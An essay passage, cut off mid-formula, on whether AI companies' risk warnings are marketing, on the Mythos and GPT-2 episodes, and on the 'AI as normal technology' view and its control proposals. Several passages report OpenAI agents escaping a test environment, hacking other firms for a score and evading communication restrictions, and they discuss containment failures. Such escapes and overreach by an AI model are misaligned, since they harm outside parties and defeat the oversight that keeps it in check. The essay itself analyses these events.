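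In September 2026 the writer Richard Seymour applied the word to people inside the industry, in his Jacobin article *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*. The critics Vinsel describes go wrong by accepting a company's claims without checking them, and their motives hardly matter. When the company itself gives the warning, its motives come under suspicion.

Other writers have described the gain differently. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, focuses mainly on investors and customers. He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that an AI able to wipe out civilisation would surely be able to answer work emails. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, focuses more on authority. He argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations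 no one else can understand, so the public assumes these men must also know best about the dangers.

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies benefit politically from warnings of danger. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. He says that while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act in 2023, talk of future catastrophe made documented problems such as deepfakes look small and suggested that only the companies could control what they had made.

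### Does frightening people pay?

In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick report warning that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and adding that nothing can be done while less cautious carmakers exist. He finds this absurd and thinks AI companies have been doing much the same.

But the comparison is also a problem for the marketing argument. Ford would never publish such a report, because it would sell fewer trucks. Kayser-Bril's own historical examples also count against that argument. When scientists linked smoking to disease, American cigarette companies agreed in December 1953 to keep asking for more research, and the nuclear industry has always played down the risk from its reactors. Companies with dangerous products have usually denied the danger, so anyone who thinks AI companies profit from announcing it has to explain why they are different.

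A warning of danger could plausibly help sell AI, because a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would presumably also be clever enough to do a lot of paid work. Cigarettes are different, since a more carcinogenic cigarette is no better as a cigarette. An investor who hears the warning about AI may remember only the paid work. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity" (*What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*).

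But the public and lawmakers hear these warnings too. Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular. After a researcher at Anthropic resigned with a warning in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). A company that wanted only to raise its share price would be taking a considerable risk by issuing warnings that encourage such bills.

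The content of the warning also matters. "Our new model is too powerful to release" makes the model sound impressive. "We don't know how to control what we are building" still implies that the system will be powerful, but it is a much worse advertisement. The first step of the argument is therefore plausible for some warnings and doubtful for others.

### How much a motive weakens a warning

A claim isn't false just because someone has a motive to make it. Drug companies have a strong motive to say their vaccines work, and many vaccines do work. But if someone would make a claim whether or not it was true, we learn little from hearing them make it.

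Bayes' rule shows how much a warning should change our minds:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × P(warning if danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a company would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and, because warnings are good for business, with probability 0.6 if it were not. An outsider with nothing to sell would warn with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. These numbers are invented, as is the 10% chance of danger that the reader in the table starts with.

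| Speaker | P(warning if danger is real) | P(warning if not) | Likelihood ratio | Reader's 10% after a warning | Reader's 10% after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Outsider | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 36% | 6% |
| Someone who warns equally often either way | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The company's warning raises a 10% chance of danger to about 14% (odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9), and the outsider's warning raises it to about 36% (5 to 9). So the critics are right that we should heavily discount the company's warning. But it would be worthless as evidence only if the company were equally likely to warn whether or not the danger existed. The third step of the argument depends on this, and showing that a company profits from warnings doesn't establish it.

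The dispute is over how often AI companies would warn about a harmless technology. Someone who thinks they nearly always would should give their warnings little weight. Someone persuaded by the examples of the tobacco and nuclear companies might put the probability of such warnings much lower than 0.6.

The same calculation applies to people who say there is no danger. An investor who would lose money if governments restricted AI might have a 90% chance of calling it safe if it were safe, and a 60% chance if it were dangerous. His reassurance would lower the reader's estimate of the probability of danger only from 10% to about 7%. David Sacks, whose criticisms of Anthropic are discussed below, was a venture capitalist before he advised President Trump. This is a reason to give his reassurance less weight too, but it doesn't affect whether his arguments are good.

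Whether to discount someone's testimony also matters less once they give reasons that others can check. Seymour, for one, doesn't rely on motive alone. He argues in Jacobin that a large language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat. In his view, describing a model as having goals may be useful to researchers, but it only summarizes what the model regularly does. He says the case for catastrophe treats these supposed goals as real causes that can generate further goals, such as self-preservation.

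This objection is stronger than the one about marketing, because it would apply even if the people giving the warnings had nothing to sell. But it leaves some of the worry in place. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked other companies to get a higher score, and the harm to those companies was much the same whether or not the agents really wanted the score. Whether models will come to seek power because it is useful is a harder question, but the answer doesn't depend on anyone's sales motives.

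### Warnings from people with less to sell

Warnings about AI are older than the AI companies, which we would not expect if the companies had invented the danger for marketing. I. J. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic was. Seymour says that fear of AI was part of the justification for starting OpenAI.

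Ball knows this history and mentions both Bostrom and Stephen Hawking. He argues that the industry has capitalised on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. That could well explain why the idea that AI is dangerous became so prominent after 2022, but not why people who had no AI company believed it before then.

Some people who warn of danger today also have little to gain from AI sales. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers. In September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a chance of extinction above 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable", as Ball recounts. Yoshua Bengio, whose published estimate is 20%, is an academic. Academics may want attention and campaigners need donors, but neither motive depends on investors believing in a particular company's product.

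Independence doesn't make people right, and it is hard to find a famous AI researcher who has never had ties to the industry. Hinton was working for Google in 2016 when he made his mistaken forecast about radiologists.

The better critics have mostly given up the idea that the warnings are lies. Seymour accepts that the Anthropic researchers he criticises speak in good faith. Serazio says their warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", and that a statement can be both an alarm and an advertisement. Ball thinks that the industry has come to believe its own myth.

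A sincere belief can still survive because it is useful. In Seymour's account, people at AI companies justify their work by the risk itself, arguing that if conscientious developers hold back, worse ones will build the technology. Anyone who accepts this can fear AI and still feel responsible while building it. A company founded on that belief will probably hire people who share it, and employees who lose it face an awkward decision about whether to stay. But this reply is no longer the original argument, because its second step was that insiders warn people *in order to* make money. The charge is now that they are biased, which we should take seriously but is much harder to measure.

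Warnings are also weaker evidence when the speakers share assumptions. If ten independent warnings each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would multiply the odds of danger by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Warnings from ten colleagues who have read the same books and talk regularly provide far less evidence than that. Likewise, the 1,200 or more AI workers who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter provide far less evidence than the same number of independent speakers would.

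According to West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026), people who promise abundance and people who predict doom belong to the same movement. Both expect enormous change soon, and their dispute over whether it will be wonderful or catastrophic is "essentially a sectarian disagreement". There is some truth in this. But the founders of Mechanize share Paul Christiano's faith in progress without his fear, so that faith can't be the only reason he is afraid.

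### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules made to restrain an industry end up serving the companies in it. For example, an established company may welcome expensive safety rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

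Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was going (Lee 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

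By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for help to slow down AI development. Sacks, who had left his White House job in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, told them to slow down without it. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports his argument that if the companies didn't want superintelligence, they could agree among themselves not to build it. He said they should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop demanding an approval process that would replace ordinary product liability. He also told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

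His suspicion about the waiver is reasonable. Antitrust law exists because companies that agree to hold back a product usually do so to raise its price. A company can slow down alone without a waiver, but then its rivals overtake it, which is why the companies want an agreement. An honest request would look much like a self-interested one, so we can learn more from the details of a proposed rule. A rule that required the same paperwork from start-ups as from large companies would protect the large companies. A rule that applied only to developers with billions of dollars in revenue would fall mainly on Anthropic and OpenAI, although it might still put off a challenger close to the threshold.

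Sacks and Kayser-Bril both accuse the industry of using fear to influence governments, but they describe opposite results. Sacks says the fear produced too many rules. Kayser-Bril says it produced too few, because Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the companies' language about extinction in September 2023, praised voluntary rules they had designed, and months later pushed to weaken the AI Act. Both accounts could be true, since Washington and Brussels are different places and the companies don't all want the same thing. But if strict rules and weak rules both count as evidence that the companies are using fear to influence governments, no outcome could count as evidence against it.

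Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Official documents from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 listed no risk of societal collapse from AI, but by late 2023 politicians were talking about extinction. He also points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and then didn't observe it. That looks bad, but executives who sincerely wanted everybody to stop and weren't prepared to stop alone would behave the same way. The release of GPT-4 that same month may also help explain the timing, since it changed the minds of people who had nothing to do with the AI Act.

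People can fear both AI and regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules either. The charge of regulatory capture is about who should design the rules. AI companies may lobby for rules that favour them even if the danger they warn of is real.

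### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in passable prose. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger and larger versions over the following months.

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. Crawford recalled in 2026 that the mixture of safety language, partial access and suspense won the company a lot of publicity. He accepted that the company may have been concerned about safety, but thought hype was "definitely part of the outcome".

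OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The public now uses far more capable models every day, so the warning about GPT-2 itself looks overcautious. This somewhat favours the sceptics, but the nine-month delay gave people time to study the smaller versions, and OpenAI presented it partly as practice for later models that might really be dangerous. Nobody at OpenAI had said that GPT-2 could take over the world, so the episode shows only that a company can overestimate how soon people will misuse a model.

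### Mythos

The next company was Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said the model could find and exploit flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. It refused to release the model publicly. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group of organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

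Trent, in *Anthropic's Mythos*, wondered whether the announcement was "carefully crafted hype" and compared such announcements to catnip for the technology press. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, called it "a PR success, if nothing else", and told Scientific American that many professors in his field thought the model was roughly what they had expected.

Others in the field disagreed from the start. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on the day of the announcement that restricting the model "sounds necessary to me" (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). Alex Stamos, a security executive, called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The article's author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

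At first the public had to take much of this on trust, which is when a commercial motive matters most. Anthropic said that Mythos had found critical flaws in every widely used operating system and web browser, but 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and the company had disclosed only a fraction of them.

Then outsiders began to test the model. The British government's AI Security Institute published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute thought the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared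 with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The institute cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test couldn't show whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. Martin compared it to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Mythos also failed a second simulation, called Cooling Tower. But *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that in May a newer version completed the first attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

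The most telling evidence came from software that people use. At a meeting in mid-May, a Microsoft engineer asked whether Mythos had lived up to Anthropic's hype, and a manager answered "Yes", according to a recording viewed by ProPublica. In April, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. Internal documents described by CPO Magazine indicate that it found at least 500 flaws of moderate or greater severity in Microsoft's products in the first month, and that the company expected to spend months fixing the serious ones. The Microsoft employees weren't speaking for publication and had no obvious reason to make Anthropic look good.

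In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* that tests with Mythos had also exposed weaknesses in secret government systems.

Small projects had a similar experience. The maintainer of radare2, a free tool for analysing software, signed up for Anthropic's scanning service in October and received 372 reports of flaws two weeks later. He writes in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) that he could test every one and found no false positives, even though he had already fixed the bugs that a rival OpenAI system had found earlier in the year. He also notes that a single version of the Firefox browser, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found.

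So the claim about what Mythos could do has held up well. The claim about how much harm it would cause is harder to judge, because Anthropic restricted the model and defenders used the time to make repairs. A lack of disasters could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was smaller than advertised. Swire expected the harm to be far below the worst case. He also warned that security companies have their own reasons to emphasise severe threats. His warning applies to the consultants in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026), who sell help with managing flaws. They say that Mythos has made boards of directors listen and has led clients to rethink how they manage flaws.

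Withholding the model also cost Anthropic less than it might seem. The company gave up public sales for only about nine weeks. *Claude Mythos Release Date and What We Know So Far*, from mythos.one, dates the release of Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to 9 June. Meanwhile, Anthropic had the world's attention, and some of the world's richest companies were trying out its product. The announcement was probably good marketing, but it was also largely true, and the tests that established this would have given the same results whatever Anthropic's motives.

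### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

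More than 100 million people had seen the posts by the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still works there, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for solving the problem (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon had just called Anthropic irresponsible, but its head, Dario Amodei, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Amodei published his first proposal for slowing AI down in the same month.

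Seymour found the company's tolerance suspicious. He asks why a senior employee would make such a statement with official approval, and his answer is criti-hype. Ball was struck that a junior researcher had set off the panic by repeating warnings that were years old, and that journalists hardly asked how he would know. These critics didn't speak for the whole left. On the day Coxon resigned, *Jacobin*, which would later publish Seymour's essay, ran Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats the risk as real and the industry's power as the obstacle to managing it. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) advised readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

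The resignation would have been a peculiar form of marketing. Coxon told the public that his employer was behaving recklessly, and Hubinger told them that it didn't know how to make its product safe. Coxon also says that he left two months before his stock options vested, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. If so, he gave up a direct share in any value the publicity had for Anthropic. Serazio's version of the argument is consistent with all this, because it doesn't require anyone to have planned the effect. But that version is about how investors hear the warning, and it doesn't address Coxon's reasons for giving it.

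Nobody can yet check Coxon's forecast the way the AI Security Institute checked Mythos, because the end of the decade is more than three years away. Giving up money is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he is right, since people have given up far more for false beliefs. At work he would have seen up close how quickly the models were improving, but he would have learned less about whether a future model would try to take over or whether anyone could stop it.

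## The case that AI will spread slowly and stay under control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can keep control of AI, and their reasons don't assume the technology will disappoint. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, "AI as Normal Technology", compares AI to electricity and the internet and describes a world with far more advanced AI than today's. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told a conference of machine-learning researchers in July 2026, in a talk he published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026).

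Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that the effects of AI will depend on what people and institutions do with it, as with earlier technologies. Some critics accept much of this but object to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market in 2035, but expects AI to change what it means to be human more than any earlier invention did. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* finds the word odd for a future in which machines could gradually replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor have since written that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title.

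Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and give no probabilities, which limits what their essay can show about the chance of catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith first estimated the risk at about 5%, so he too thought a future without catastrophe was most likely. A reader could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the most likely future and still worry about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

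### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into stages that move at different speeds. The table follows Narayanan's slides, which split diffusion into two stages.

| Stage | How researchers measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation, or building products | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Products must be reliable as well as capable, and the last problems are the hardest |
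| Early adoption | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Firms have to reorganise, and laws and norms have to change |

Rapid progress in the laboratory speeds up the first stage but may do little to speed up the last, so they say a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't count against their view. Most news about AI models therefore doesn't test this view, and evidence for or against it has to come from how people use the models.

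The limits are tightest where mistakes can kill. Epic, which sells software for hospital records, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly flagging cases that doctors already suspected. After failures like this, hospitals have good reason to adopt complex models slowly.

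Self-driving cars took decades for a related reason. Developers needed experience on real roads to make the cars safer, but could only put more cars on the road once the cars were safe enough. Narayanan expects a similar loop to slow AI in general, because models have learned most of what they can from the internet and now have to learn by doing. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay's assumptions, covers the case where nobody can develop AGI without using it in the real world. Slow adoption would then delay dangerous AI as well as useful AI. The assumption looks weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and a model can practise without customers.

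The main example is the electrification of factories, which took about forty years because owners had to rearrange their buildings around the new motors. According to *AI's three stage revolution*, factories at first kept the belts and pulleys of the steam age and drove them with electricity. By this comparison, a law firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is at the same stage as those early factories.

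AI doesn't need new buildings or wiring, though, and a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and think it explains why AI feels so much faster than earlier technologies. In the 1990s the price of getting online fell gradually, so many people had already tried the internet at work or at a friend's house before they paid for it themselves. With AI, everyone has to decide immediately whether to use each new ability. But people don't necessarily use what they have access to. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

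### Adoption, profit and revenue

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup reported in November that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year but only 16% use it daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). In McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies said that AI had affected their operating profit at all, and that share had stopped growing.

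These figures fit with AI spreading slowly. Narayanan makes the same point in his slides with older figures. About 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which would raise labour productivity by less than 1%. McKinsey's 37% is weaker evidence of this than it may look, because it is the share of companies that report any effect. That share could stay the same while the effect within those companies became much larger.

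AI companies' revenue, by contrast, has grown quickly. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose more than sixfold during 2025, and by July 2026 the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in November.

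Both sets of figures can be right. The Census data counts a firm once whether one employee asks a chatbot to tidy up an email or a hundred programmers run AI agents all night, but the second firm pays far more. Revenue can therefore grow quickly while the number of firms using AI grows slowly. Revenue measures what customers spend, which for some may be more than they gain. Even $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's economic output.

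Even so, the revenue figures count against the expectation that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. At least one industry, software, has changed how it works within a few years, and it is the industry that builds AI. Narayanan said in his July talk that AI researchers were the first to face the question of how to adapt. If AI speeds up AI research, only a few companies need to adopt it for the feedback loop to work, and slow adoption in other industries would not hold them back.

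### Whether slow diffusion leaves time to correct mistakes

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for low catastrophic risk depends both on slow economic change and on people using the extra time to find and correct errors and to keep control of AI systems as they improve.

Slow adoption helps prevent accidents. If a few hospitals try a tool like Epic's and it fails, others can learn from them before they buy it. But slow adoption does much less to stop someone who wants to cause harm, because a criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's network doesn't have to retrain the staff or satisfy a regulator.

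The journalist Derek Thompson made a similar division in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). He agreed that AI was affecting the labour market slowly, noting that US unemployment was below 5% and economic growth was average. But he thought that AI's abilities emerge too unpredictably for people to treat its dangers as normal. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They said their argument about misuse had always been separate from their argument about slow adoption. It depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society prepares.

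If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, someone could accept all their evidence about jobs and productivity and still expect a wave of AI-assisted attacks next year. This matters because readers often take the slow spread of AI at work as reassurance about everything else.

Slow diffusion also can't prevent harm from systems that no customer has used yet. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But OpenAI was still evaluating its agents when they escaped in July 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recounted that hundreds of agents helped hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other OpenAI agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, and still others attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code to it. Kapoor and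 Narayanan conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation.

They think these events support their "continuity hypothesis", which says roughly that AI will become more dangerous gradually and that people will notice the early signs. The agents were far from causing serious harm and hid their tracks badly, and the public reacted fiercely. This is a fair account of 2026, and the events are the sort of early warnings Carlsmith hoped for.

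But the incidents don't tell us how long the useful interval will last. We would expect to catch the agents that hide their tracks badly. The interval lasts until agents can hide them well, so its length depends on how fast capability improves. Narayanan and Kapoor's own hypothesis therefore gives us a reason to care about that speed, although they wrote in 2025 that we needn't worry about it so much.

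### Capability, power and control

Many arguments for catastrophe assume that a machine much more intelligent than people could take control. Narayanan and Kapoor separate what a system can do from how much power it has over the world. A chess program can beat every human player but has no power outside the game. *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, makes a related point by showing how awkward it is to define intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals. By that definition, Donald Trump may be the most intelligent person alive, and Stalin may have been the most intelligent ever. Both men's power came largely from their offices and other people's obedience, and a machine doesn't gain either by being good at abstract reasoning.

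The distinction is sound, but capable systems can also acquire power. An agent that is good at hacking can break into computers nobody gave it access to, as OpenAI's agents did. People may also give AI systems power because doing so saves money.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose limiting what AI systems can do even if their goals are wrong. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. Auditors test the agent before it starts work and check it again every few months. The agent can reach only the systems it needs, which include payments but not personnel files (security engineers call this least privilege). Other software monitors the payments, and a circuit breaker stops them if the total passes a daily limit. If the monitoring software breaks, a fail-safe blocks all payments until someone repairs it.

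In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it didn't "even seem particularly hard" and needed no scientific breakthroughs. A year later they were more cautious. They still thought that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that an extra dollar spent on control would probably do more good than one spent on alignment. But they said that control was not a solved problem and that controlling more capable agents would depend on investing enough in it. They also admitted they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. And because AI's abilities are so uneven, they had underestimated how quickly it could improve in some fields, such as hacking.

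Within a few weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI. If organisations that specialise in testing dangerous agents leave gaps in containment, ordinary firms will probably leave more.

Competition makes this worse. Suppose an agent does a task in 5 minutes and a person needs an hour to check the result. A firm that checks everything finishes one task every 65 minutes, while a rival that checks nothing finishes 13 in the same time. The first firm will be tempted to check less, especially if the agent rarely makes a visible mistake.

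Narayanan and Kapoor argue that markets and regulators punish unsafe products, and self-driving cars are a good example. In October 2023, a car made by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year, while Waymo, a more careful rival, kept growing. But it was clear what the Cruise car had done and whose car it was. When an AI agent harms a stranger through several hacked computers, it may be much harder to tell who should pay. Narayanan and Kapoor now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

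A more basic objection is that AI may also become better than people at controlling AI. The blogger theahura, in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), sees no reason why machines couldn't learn to do any human job, "including manage other AIs". Companies could pay people for recordings of their work and train the next model on them. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work.

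Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will leave people far behind at most tasks. Enormous amounts of calculation help in chess, but they think this is true of few real-world tasks. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution on the African savannah didn't select for the best possible forecasting, so we have no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human intelligence is special because of our mastery of tools, not our biology, and that those tools include AI, so better AI also makes people more capable.

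This answer makes the comparison hard to score. Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which one could describe as a machine doing what mathematicians had failed to do since 1859, or as a mathematician using an excellent tool. On Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, the second description is at least as good. But if AI's achievements count as human ability whenever a person is using it, then the fact that humans are keeping up is little evidence about whether they could stop the AI if it did something they didn't want.

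### Resilience or restricted access

Kapoor and Narayanan expect capable models to remain widely available, so they would rather prepare society for misuse than try to keep AI from people who might misuse it. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Nothing comparable limits AI, because the main techniques are public, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict more and more models and research, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could still make those restrictions ineffective.

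Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In cybersecurity, building it includes paying people to report flaws and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. To guard against biological attacks, they want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders better. They point out that automatic tools for finding software flaws have been "superhuman" for years, and that defenders gained a lot from them. But in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could take major websites offline, and they expect another rough period. They accept that briefly restricting access may help defenders prepare.

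Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory of diffusion counts against this plan. If institutions take decades to adopt AI that would make them money, they may also be slow to adopt it for defence. The two mention that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. An attacker can start with a model and some spare time, but a small hospital needs a budget, trained staff and approval before it can use AI to defend itself. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the US government is bad at this sort of work and has done little of it so far. They warn that if it doesn't improve, it may have to fall back on more burdensome and less effective restrictions.

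### If AI begins to improve itself

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said their framework would apply even if AI learned to improve itself. They argued that many limits on AI's power come from outside the AI, such as the time people and organisations need to adapt, so an AI couldn't remove them by redesigning itself. They admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if self-improvement succeeded.

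The exception had been in a footnote, but by July 2026 Narayanan was telling an audience that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He still wasn't very worried about it, and he thought no laboratory result would suddenly put everybody out of work.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a research organisation that will study, among other things, how close AI is to improving itself. They expect capability to keep growing quickly, but they see a widening gap between capability on tasks that a computer can mark and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers "unambiguously".

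That agrees with METR's finding that none of the tests designed by AI models were useful, but it doesn't show that the feedback loop is harmless. AI could still greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people choose the questions. Dario Amodei thinks this is already happening. The disagreement has narrowed since 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor now name one kind of rapid progress that might overturn their view and are trying to measure it.

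### LeCun's technical argument

Yann LeCun is at least as calm as Narayanan and Kapoor, for different reasons. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and used to be Meta's chief AI scientist. He told Fortune he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He thinks large language models are a dead end, and he left Meta to start AMI Labs, which works on an alternative (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He also thinks developers can build controllable systems to replace these models.

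He supports the first claim by comparing amounts of data. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports that a large model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens (roughly, words) of about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second.

Model: 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

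So the child has received about as much data through the eyes as the model gets from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much anyone learns. Two seconds of looking at a bedroom wall provide as many bytes as several long novels. Children blind from birth receive none of this visual data, yet they grow up to be as intelligent as other people. Current models also learn not only from text but from images and from practising tasks that a computer can mark.

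The results of 2026 count heavily against another of LeCun's arguments. In talks in 2023, he said that models which write one token at a time would inevitably go wrong in long answers. If each step has a probability p of an error that ruins the answer, an answer of n steps is correct with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ,

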